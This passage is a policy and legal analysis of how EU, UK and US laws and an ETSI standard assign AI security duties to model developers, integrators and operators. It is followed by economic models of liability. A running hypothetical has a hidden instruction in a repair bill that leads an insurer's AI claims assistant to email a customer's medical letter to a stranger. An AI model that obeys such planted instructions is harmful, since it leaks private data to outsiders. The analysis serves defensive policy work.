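Neither the UK Code nor the European standard creates a legal duty. Binding laws impose some similar duties, but they assign them to different roles, and several of these laws have yet to take effect. As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Act imposes security duties only on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report certain flaws and attacks. The UK bill that could cover AI developers is still before Parliament, and the main US guidance is voluntary.

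### How a voluntary standard can become binding

A contract is the simplest way to make these duties legally binding. The insurer could require the integrator to meet every "shall" provision of the European standard, and could claim for breach of contract if the integrator skipped the tests before deployment. Where a provision applies to "Developers and/or System Operators", the contract would also have to state which firm does the work.

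Public buyers can make compliance with a standard a condition of a tender, but this affects only firms that want the contract. Procurement rules in the UK and the EU also generally require buyers to accept equivalent evidence.

A law can also refer to a standard, which in the EU is usually a harmonised standard. Following one is voluntary, but if a firm does, authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). In a technical report that compares the AI Act with its own work, ETSI (2025) explains that for a standard to be harmonised, the EU has to request it and a reference to it has to appear in the EU's Official Journal.

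EN 304 223 grew out of the UK Code, not an EU request, and does not appear to meet either condition. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act, and they have been drafting a separate standard on AI cyber security (prEN 18282). Following EN 304 223 may make it easier for a firm to comply with the AI Act, but it does not give the firm a presumption of conformity.

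The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* suggested that ETSI's earlier standard for connected devices, EN 303 645, might become the basis for standards under EU law on radio equipment. CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a different series, EN 18031, and the Commission cited that one. ETSI's AI standard could likewise influence the people who draft harmonised standards without becoming one.

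### The AI Act puts system security on the provider

The AI Act's security duties for systems apply only to those it classes as high-risk. These are systems with a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and systems that form a safety component of products such as lifts. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the duties, so the dates are now:

- 2 August 2025 for the security of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55), with the Commission able to enforce it from 2 August 2026
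- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems with a listed use (Articles 15, 25 and 26)
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers (the same articles)

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection, but a repair bill with a hidden instruction is arguably an input designed to make a model err. The duty falls on the provider alone, whereas ETSI makes developers and system operators jointly responsible for withstanding attacks.

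Suppose the insurer also handles claims in Ireland, so that EU law applies. The Act classifies systems by the decisions they affect rather than by their exposure to attack. It lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not summarising claims, so the insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. Article 15 would therefore not apply, even though a hidden instruction could make the assistant send out medical letters.

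This could change even if the software stayed the same. If the insurer started using the assistant to set health insurance premiums, it would change the system's intended purpose and make it high-risk. Under Article 25, the insurer would then become the provider and take on the Article 15 duty for a system it did not build. The integrator would have to give the insurer information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand.

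A firm also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects the system's compliance or purpose. The UK Code has no such threshold, so any adaptation can make a firm a developer.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. This is stronger than ETSI's recommendation that developers share their documentation. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models.

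Deployers, the firms that use a system under their own authority, have a shorter list of duties in Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. ETSI also requires logs but sets no minimum period.

The AI Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. The European standard has no such duty. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a leaked medical letter might qualify if the system were high-risk.

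### Duties on the makers of general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must test the models against attacks, report serious incidents, and adequately secure the models and the physical infrastructure that holds them.

The word "adequate" is as vague as ETSI's "proportionate protections". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. A company that signs it has to define which attackers its security should stop, including dishonest insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state, while ETSI leaves that choice open.

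Article 53 sets another duty that already applies, and this one is more useful to the integrator. Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build those models into their own systems, so that the firms understand what the models can and cannot do. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they have systemic risk. The duty does not clearly cover how often prompt injection succeeds, so the insurer could still lack the figure it most needs.

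The model company may therefore have binding duties to secure and describe its model, but no article of the AI Act requires anyone to restrict the insurer's email tool.

### The Cyber Resilience Act covers products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and hardware sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the firm that makes a product, or has it made, and sells it under its own name. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to design products based on a risk assessment, check third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. They will also have to keep a software bill of materials, which the European standard on AI security does not require.

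The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe security incident, has 24 hours to send a warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must also inform the affected users. ETSI requires developers to pass on security updates and information about unresolved threats, but sets no deadline.

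Whether the Act covers the insurer's assistant depends on how the integrator supplies it. If the insurer installs it as a program, the assistant is a product and the integrator is its manufacturer. A service that runs entirely in the cloud generally falls outside the Act. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the rules cover cloud services that support a product's function, such as one that manages a smart lock remotely. But the Act counts such a service as part of the product only if the manufacturer designed the software or took responsibility for its design, so a model that another company developed and hosts would probably not count.

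As an ordinary user, the insurer would have no duties under the Act, so leaving every claims file open to every employee would not breach it, though it might breach another law.

Some products will fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid duplication, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act says that a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the cyber security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider still has to meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore matter more to a provider of an AI product than EN 304 223.

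The first of these standards appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning. The Commission expects more than 30 standards in total, and ETSI is responsible for many of the ones on particular types of product. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists the drafts ETSI released in August, which cover products such as browsers, firewalls and connected toys. None covers AI systems as a category. A manufacturer of an AI assistant would have to rely on the general standard and decide for itself how its principles apply to a language model.

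### Laws that already apply to the insurer

The laws that bind the insurer today are not about AI. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that providers and deployers of AI agents face several overlapping frameworks, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, for financial firms, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

Data protection law, which is very similar in the UK and the EU, requires appropriate security from the data controller and from any processor that handles personal data for it. In the case of the leaked medical letter, the insurer is the controller and the integrator is probably a processor. If the integrator discovered the leak, it would have to tell the insurer without undue delay. The insurer would normally have 72 hours from learning of the leak to notify the regulator, and would have to tell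 the customer if the risk to them was high. ETSI's provisions don't give this customer an agreed process, so the older data protection law is clearer here.

DORA has applied to most insurers in the EU since January 2025. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to provide for help during incidents and, for important functions, rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The insurer's Irish business could use these terms to demand evidence that a model company would never give a small shop.

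### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations on network and information systems, which cover services such as energy, transport and drinking water. The Bill's three main changes, according to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, would bring more types of organisation into scope, make incident reporting stricter, and widen the powers of regulators and the government.

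The Bill would affect the insurer's assistant mainly through the integrator. The regulations don't cover insurers as essential services, but the Bill adds managed service providers, which look after other organisations' IT systems. An integrator that maintained the assistant could qualify as a managed service provider if it were large enough. Smaller firms could be covered as "critical suppliers". The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that this category exists because size is an imperfect measure of risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

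Regulated firms would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that managed service providers, digital service providers and data centre operators would then have to identify and inform the customers likely to have suffered harm. The duty would also cover significant incidents that compromise security without interrupting a service, which matters for AI because an assistant that leaks files usually keeps working. However, a single leaked letter might not be significant enough to report. Because the duty applies to incidents, it also would not oblige the integrator to pass on the model company's warning about hidden instructions.

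The Bill did not originally single out AI. On 12 October 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against AI cyber risks and loss of control, for instance through near-miss reporting (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is intended to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow.

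Critics read the new clause more broadly. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The developer of an AI model, even an open-weight one, could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model.

The two accounts are compatible because the government could make modest use of a broad power at first. Firms would learn most of the details about how duties are divided from the later regulations. The government has also resisted calls from the House of Lords to regulate AI vendors through the Bill and prefers voluntary safeguards, according to ThreatCluster's *UK Cyber Bill Excludes AI Vendors Amid Rising Concerns*. The clause therefore looks like a way to reach developers whose models support essential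 services rather than a plan to make the whole UK Code compulsory.

The Bill is close to its final form but is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and rejected at least one by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

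### The United States relies mostly on guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has two projects that resemble the European standard. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attacks that use AI. Only the first overlaps with ETSI's requirements.

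The other project is a set of "control overlays", which select and adapt measures from NIST's large catalogue of security controls. NIST planned separate overlays for using generative AI, fine-tuning predictive models, running one agent or several, and developing AI. An organisation would choose the overlay that matches its activity, so the insurer would not have to read provisions meant for a model company. Both projects are voluntary for private firms, but federal agencies have to use the underlying catalogue, and an agency that adopts an overlay could pass the overlay's requirements on to contractors.

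Some of these duties are binding under state law. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. The law applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It does not set a required level of security, so a developer could comply by following a modest framework. It places no duties on system operators.

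New York's financial regulator requires the insurers it licenses to run a cyber security programme and to have a policy on the security of outside suppliers, whether or not AI is involved.

### How the roles compare

The table matches ETSI's two main roles with the nearest roles in each law.

| Law | Nearest to developer | Nearest to system operator | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Deployer | A firm that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if it built nothing |
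| AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider of the model | None | Light fine-tuning makes a firm a developer but not a provider |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | None | A developer of a purely hosted service is generally outside the Act |
| Data protection law | None | Controller or processor | The roles depend on who handles personal data and why, not on who built the system |
| UK Bill | Critical supplier, in some cases | Operator of an essential service, or managed service provider | Duties depend on a firm's sector, size and importance |
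| California's Act | Large frontier developer | None | Most developers are too small |

ETSI's definitions and the AI Act may classify the insurer differently. Under ETSI's definitions, the insurer is a system operator because the integrator created the assistant. Under the AI Act, a firm can be a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the assistant were high-risk and the insurer launched it under its own brand, the insurer could be both provider and deployer, even if its contract called it only "the operator".

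An integrator that only maintains the assistant is a system operator under the European standard. It is probably not a deployer, because it does not use the assistant under its own authority, and it is not a provider, because it did not develop the assistant or put its name on it. Its AI security duties would therefore come almost entirely from its contract.

The threshold at which adapting a model creates duties also differs. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. An insurer that fine-tuned a large model on old claims would use far less than that, but ETSI would still expect it to protect the new weights and test the new model.

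The AI Act has no role equivalent to the data custodian. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for the quality of its training data, and the deployer is responsible for the input data it controls. A company that sells datasets may have to sign a written agreement with the provider, but it does not have a custodian's general duty to judge whether a system's use is appropriate for the data.

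### Should the requirements be mandatory?

Most respondents to the UK's 2024 consultation supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, though some wanted mandatory rules immediately. The technology trade association techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

In its full response, techUK argued mainly that the necessary standards already exist, and pointed to ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, ISO 42001 on the governance of AI and NIST's framework for secure software. Its members thought the government should apply these to AI and add specific controls where they fell short. They also complained that the AI code and the government's code for software vendors were almost completely different, even though AI systems are software. A firm that had to satisfy both would use scarce specialists' time matching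 one code's requirements to the other's.

The evidence on vulnerabilities partly supports them, since most of the flaws that Wang, Zhao and colleagues found in language-model software were traditional. But a general standard would not require the model company to warn the integrator about a threat it cannot resolve, or specify who records the source of training data. The objection is stronger against the AI code's repetition than against the division of duties.

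One techUK member doubted that the United States and China would accept a standard from a European organisation, and saw more customer demand for NIST's approach. Adoption by national standards bodies in Europe does not show that either country would accept it.

Opponents of mandates also worry about access to the best models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Regulation could explain the gap between the UK and the EU. But the UK had no general AI law at the time, so other causes must explain at least part of its 7%. The comparison also does not separate the effects of security rules from those of rules on privacy, competition or content.

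Baroness Lloyd, the UK's cyber security minister, also argued that regulating AI vendors would not stop hostile actors from misusing AI. This may be true of a criminal with a downloaded model, but it is a weak objection to requirements like ETSI's, which are meant to protect the insurer's assistant from that criminal.

Supporters of mandates can point to the Ipsos survey, in which only 24% of businesses that used or were considering AI had security practices for it. They also argue that voluntary rules favour the stronger party. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the often weaker firms that deploy their systems. The committee was mainly concerned with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, but the same imbalance lets a model company refuse to share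 its test results. A House of Lords committee has also called for stronger regulation of cyber security in general. According to Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026), the committee found that the Bill falls short of the security standards the country needs, and urged ministers to widen the scope of regulation and give regulators the resources to enforce it.

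### What happened with connected devices

The UK has followed a voluntary security code with legislation before. In October 2018 it published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for consumer devices such as smart speakers and baby monitors. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024.

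techUK attributes the change from code to law to "a lack of adherence". The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, surveyed device makers around the world every year and found that about 10% had a public policy for receiving vulnerability reports in 2018 and about 27% in 2022. Adoption therefore rose considerably while the code was voluntary, but nearly three-quarters of makers still lacked one of its simplest measures after four years. The sample included firms that may never have sold anything in the UK, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the code. They also predate the start of the legal duties, which makes them evidence that voluntary adoption was slow and not evidence that the law solved the problem.

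Parliament made only part of the code compulsory. The law's three main requirements are that manufacturers avoid universal default passwords, publish a way to report security problems, and state how long a product will receive security updates. An inspector can check each of these with little room for dispute. Few of ETSI's AI provisions are as easy to check. A regulator could establish whether a developer had published a hash or a disclosure policy, but would struggle to fine a firm for protections that were not "proportionate", or to decide which of two firms had breached an "and/or" provision. If the UK legislates for AI in the same way, it will probably have to choose a few provisions and rewrite some of them.

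The comparison is limited because a smart speaker usually has one manufacturer that controls its software, and the buyer is a consumer who cannot be expected to secure it. The insurer's assistant involves three firms, and the insurer makes some of the most important security decisions. A law that placed every duty on the developer, as the devices law does on manufacturers and sellers, would not cover the insurer's permissions and logs.

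The slow pace of regulation is another problem. techUK estimated that moving from voluntary codes to regulation takes roughly eight years. That presumably includes the policy work before the earlier code, because its legal duties began only five and a half years after it was published. If the AI code took the same five and a half years, mandatory requirements would arrive in mid-2030. techUK asked the government to explain how it would measure uptake of the AI code and decide whether to regulate. The government did not ask businesses in its 2025 survey whether they had heard of the code, so ministers have little basis for judging whether the voluntary approach is working.

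A voluntary standard can also gain force if buyers can see who follows it. ETSI supplemented its standard for connected devices with a product testing method, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that manufacturers could use such tests to obtain security labels, including one from the German government. Until ETSI publishes an equivalent testing guide for AI systems, the insurer would find it hard to reward an integrator that meets the standard over one that only claims to.

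## On what grounds should a duty go to one party rather than another?

The European standard and the laws divide security duties differently, usually without explaining why a duty falls on a particular party. Lawyers and economists have several tests for assigning duties. A duty could go to the party that controls the faulty component, knows most about the danger, can prevent the harm most cheaply, profits from the activity or can afford to compensate the victims.

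Many duties go to the same party whichever test is used. Protecting model weights, for example, falls to the model company, which controls the weights, knows how it stores them and can protect them more cheaply than anyone else. Defence against prompt injection is harder to assign, because developers may never be able to remove the weakness from the model and each of the three firms behind the insurer's assistant could prevent part of the harm.

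### Five tests for one duty

Suppose again that a hidden line in a repair bill tells the assistant to email another customer's file to a stranger.

| Test | Who should defend the assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | All three firms, each for its own layer | The model company trains the model, the integrator builds the email tool and the insurer grants access to its files |
| Information | No single firm | The model company knows how often attacks work; the insurer knows what a successful attack could reach |
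| Cheapest prevention | The integrator | It can restrict email to addresses on the claim for £5,000 |
| Profit | The insurer | It let the assistant send email to save staff time |
| Ability to pay | The model company or the insurer | A small integrator could not cover a large claim |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports the control test. It proposes that whoever controls a layer should be liable for failures in it, and that the insurer should not be responsible for layers it cannot control just because it is recorded as the assistant's owner. This is fair, since no firm would pay for something it could not change. But the leak required failures in several layers, and the test does not determine how much each failure should count. A firm could also escape duties by giving up control, for instance by publishing a model's weights instead of hosting it.

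The information test has a different weakness. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no firm sees the whole system, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for a firm's limited view beyond the companies it contracts with. However, a firm can share information far more easily than it can hand over control of a model, so the information test is a better argument for making the model company disclose its test results than for giving it the whole duty.

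The profit test rests on the idea that it is fair for whoever gains from a risk to bear it. But all three firms profit from the assistant, and the one that profits most may be unable to prevent an attack. A firm's ability to pay matters a great deal to the customer whose file leaked, but like profit, it has little to do with whether the firm can prevent an attack.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

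The cheapest-prevention test comes mainly from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of an article on strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A court that uses this test chooses the party that should decide which precautions are worthwhile, instead of deciding that itself. The chosen party has a reason to decide well because it pays for its mistakes.

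Ordinary negligence rules can waste money. In one of their examples, an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If careless victims get no compensation, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will spend the $50. The accident is prevented, but for $45 more than necessary. A model developer could likewise skip a cheap improvement to its model if it expected every customer to buy filters.

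Calabresi and Hirschoff add in a footnote that the party best placed to compare the costs is not always the one best placed to act. With prompt injection, for example, the model company can best estimate how often attacks succeed because it sees them across thousands of customers, but the integrator can restrict the email tool.

*Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) breaks Calabresi's idea into six factors, including who can reduce the risk most cheaply, who can most cheaply do less of the risky activity, and who can best bear a loss. For the assistant, these could be three different firms. The integrator could restrict the email tool, the insurer could use the assistant only for summaries, and the model company could absorb the loss.

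Carbonara and colleagues mainly study accidents that happen even though both sides took proper care. They find that sharing the loss can work better than putting all of it on one side, as legal rules traditionally have, for example when both sides are about equally able to reduce the risk. Their model has one injurer and one victim, so it fits three firms and a customer only loosely. It is still relevant, because some prompt injections will succeed even if every firm has met every duty.

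### "Secure by design" and the operator's reply

The UK government's "secure by design" approach, set out in the 2024 call for views and repeated in January 2025, makes those who develop technology responsible for building robust security into it. The argument for this is strongest where one change protects every customer. If a developer makes its model harder to manipulate, thousands of operators benefit, including small ones that could not have done the work themselves.

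One argument for making operators responsible for preventing leaks is that only they know the context of use. The developer cannot tell whether an email with a medical letter attached is a leak or a normal message to the patient's doctor. If it had to prevent every leak, it might block both kinds of email, or turn away customers whose use of the model it could not check. An insurer using the model can look at the claim and see who should receive the letter.

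These positions are less opposed than they sound, because the government also wrote that security needs attention throughout a technology's life, and its Code gives operators duties too. Under a reasonable compromise, makers would supply safe default settings and operators would be responsible for the settings they change. The integrator would deliver the assistant able to email only addresses on the claim, and the insurer would be responsible for the extra risk if it removed that restriction.

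### Security as a joint product

Calabresi's test looks for one best party, but security often depends on what several parties do together. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models two parties that each choose how much effort to make. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* combines the two efforts, *x*₁ and *x*₂. If a working system is worth *v* to a party and each unit of effort costs it *c*, the party's expected gain is *P*(*F*) × *v* − *c* × *x*. Varian considers three forms of *F*, using a city's defences as the illustration:

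- **Total effort:** *F* is the sum of the efforts, as when a wall's strength depends on all the builders' work.
- **Weakest link:** *F* is the smaller effort, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** *F* is the larger effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

Defence against prompt injection has elements of all three. If two firms each run a filter that catches some attacks, their efforts add up. Access to files is a weakest link if an attacker can use whichever account has the fewest restrictions. A strict limit on outgoing email is a best shot against an attack that tries to email a file out, because it stops the file from leaving even if every other defence fails.

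An invented example illustrates the model. Suppose *P* = 1 − e^(−*F*), so that each extra unit of effort adds less protection than the last, and each unit costs £1m. A working system is worth £4m to the model company and £2m to the integrator. A firm working alone stops adding effort when another unit would cost more than it is worth to that firm. The model company would therefore stop at 75% reliability and the integrator at 50%.

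| Case | Who makes the effort if each firm suits itself | Reliability | Best for both firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The model company alone | 75% | 83% |
| Weakest link | Both firms equally | 50% at most | 67% |
| Best shot | One firm, normally the model company | 75% | 83% |

When security depends on the firms' total effort, the integrator free rides by doing nothing, because the model company already does more than the integrator would have done alone. The model company still does too little, because it ignores the benefit to the integrator. When security depends on the weakest link, neither firm gains by doing more than the other, so the less motivated firm sets the level for both. Adding parties that differ in how hard they find the work tends to make a total-effort system more reliable, since one of them may find it very easy, but a weakest-link system less reliable,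 since one may find it very hard.

The order in which firms act also matters. A model company usually acts first, and integrators can see what it has released. In the total-effort example, the model company would then do best by making no effort, because the integrator would provide 50% reliability. That is worth £2m to the model company and costs it nothing. If the model company provided 75% itself, it would have about £1.6m left after paying for the work. Reliability would therefore fall from 75% to 50%, even though the model company has more to lose. Varian shows that acting in sequence never makes a total-effort system more reliable. This is a good reason to put firm requirements on the party that acts first, and it supports "secure by design" even when operators are competent.

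Varian's model also limits where Calabresi's test applies. When security depends on the parties' total effort, the party with the lowest costs should pay for everyone's losses. But when it depends on the weakest link, both parties have to work, and a party that always receives full compensation has no reason to. For this case Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a level of due care and a party that falls short pays for the failure. A security standard could supply that level, although a word like "proportionate" would give a court little help.

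### The problem of many hands

A negligence rule works only if a court can find out who did what. This is difficult in government. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible, and called this the problem of many hands. Two common responses are to assign responsibility according to rank and to assign it to the whole group. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and chose to do.

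In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits her work for machine learning. All four barriers could appear after the insurer's leak. Three firms contributed to it, the model company might call the model's behaviour an unavoidable flaw, the insurer might blame "the AI", and the integrator's licence might exclude liability.

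Sharing a duty among several parties can also weaken precautions before anything goes wrong. Suppose a firm checks 60% of repair bills for hidden text when it knows no one else is checking. Three firms that each did the same independently would check 94% of the bills between them. But if each checked only 20% because it was relying on the other two, they would cover 49%, less than one firm working alone. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows formally that adding people can make a system less reliable for this reason.

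*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) finds a similar problem in accident law, which it calls the "tragedy of common safety". It arises when either of two parties could prevent an accident and neither knows which could do so more cheaply. A party that takes care pays the whole cost of doing so but reduces the risk of liability for both, so both take too little care. Fines for breaking a rule avoid this problem, because a party that ignores the rule pays even if no accident happens.

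They admit that they assume an ideal regulator. Their typical parties are also strangers, such as two drivers, who have no chance to agree on who should act. The insurer and the integrator can settle that in their contract, but the insurer has no contract with the model company. The argument therefore favours giving a named firm a specific task and checking that it is done, whereas ETSI's "and/or" provisions leave open which party must act.

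### A worked example with 100 operators

Suppose one model serves 100 operators. A breach costs £1m, and each operator has a 10% annual chance of one. For £0.5m a year, the developer could improve the model and cut this chance to 6%. Each operator could instead install a control for £20,000 a year, which would cut its chance to 5%. Together the two measures would cut it to 3%.

| Measures | Expected breaches a year | Losses | Cost of measures | Total |
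|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | £10m | £0 | £10m |
| Operator controls only | 5 | £5m | £2m | £7m |
| Developer fix only | 6 | £6m | £0.5m | £6.5m |
| Both | 3 | £3m | £2.5m | £5.5m |

If the law allowed only one party to be responsible, the developer would be the better choice. A developer that pays for every breach will make the fix, but no operator will spend £20,000 on a control, because operators lose nothing from a breach. The total cost is then £6.5m. If the operators bear all the losses instead, each will install the control, because it saves £50,000 in expected losses, but the developer will have no reason to make the fix. The total cost is then £7m.

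Splitting every loss equally does not reach £5.5m either. The developer would make the fix, but the operators would not adopt the control. After the fix, the control would reduce the expected loss at each operator by £30,000, and the operator would keep only half of that saving, which is less than the control costs. Both sides would act only if the operators bore between two-thirds and three-quarters of each loss, and a legislator without these figures would be unlikely to choose a share in that range.

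A rule of due care works better. If the developer has to pay for breaches when it hasn't made the fix, it will make the fix. The operators then bear the remaining losses, so they will install the control. But to apply the rule, a court or regulator has to know that the fix existed and was worth its cost.

Contracts could also produce the best result, whichever side is initially liable. If the operators bear the losses, the developer's fix is worth £20,000 a year to each of them once the controls are in place. The developer could pay for it by adding £5,000 to each operator's fee, and every operator would gain. If the developer bears the losses, it could offer each operator a discount of £20,000 to £30,000 for installing the control.

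These contracts depend on three conditions, one of which is that bargaining is easy. The developer can simply raise the price for all 100 operators, but if it asked for voluntary contributions instead, each operator could wait for the others to pay and still get the better model.

The firms also need to be able to check what they are paying for. An operator with the control would expect a breach about once in 20 years without the developer's fix and once in 33 years with it, so it could not tell from experience whether the developer had made the fix. The developer would also struggle to confirm that 100 operators had kept their controls switched on.

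Finally, the firms have to bear the whole loss between them. Suppose £400,000 of each £1m loss falls on customers who receive no compensation. Once the developer has made the fix, the control saves an operator only £18,000, which is less than it costs. Even firms that bargained perfectly would then agree to the fix but not the control, and the total cost to society would be £6.5m.

The operators in the example are also all alike. In practice, the control might be well worth the money for an insurer with medical files but not for a bakery whose chatbot reads only public pages.

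### When weak rules backfire

A rule that requires more security from one firm can lead another to provide less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a model of two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to safety level *b*₀. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can raise its safety to *b*₁. Revenue is proportional to the final safety level, and the firms agree how to share that revenue before either invests. The generalist's cost is proportional to *b*₀² and the specialist's to (*b*₁ − *b*₀)², so each firm pays more for each further improvement. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for one or both firms, with penalties strict enough that neither breaks the rule.

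The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which every cost and revenue coefficient is 1 and the firms share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Level the generalist provides | Final level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

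Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so the generalist has to invest if it wants a safer and more valuable product. The weak rule requires the specialist to reach 0.49 even if it starts from nothing, so the generalist can stop investing and still collect its share of the revenue. The specialist then does all the work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than before. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter.

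Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this model, some weak minimum for the specialist backfires whenever the two firms share revenue. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety. Some minimums backfired there too, when they were just below the level the firms would have reached anyway and applied mainly to the specialist.

Suitable minimum requirements for both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm would gain if both invested more, but the specialist acts last and would be tempted to invest less than it had promised. The requirements make its promise credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

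The model uses no data from real firms and includes no attackers. Its result depends on the shape of the costs and assumes that the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves out. But an integrator cannot retrain a hosted AI model to resist hidden instructions, although it can limit the damage by restricting permissions. A regulator could also avoid the trap by setting the minimum above the current level of safety, if it could measure that level. The warning is still relevant to baseline standards, which deliberately set low minimums, and would apply most clearly to a law that made only the operators' provisions compulsory.

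### A newer model without backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion: in its model, requiring a minimum amount of safety training from either a provider or the firms it serves never reduces safety. One provider serves several competing firms, which bear the cost of any accidents. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. When the provider does more, the firms do less, but the total never falls.

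Tsoy argues that the earlier model produces backfiring because it assumes quadratic costs and does not model competition and bargaining directly. Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining, but their firms agree on shares before anyone invests, while Tsoy's firms negotiate after the provider has invested. Nobody has shown which version is closer to real AI contracts, so a legislator should check for backfiring rather than expect it.

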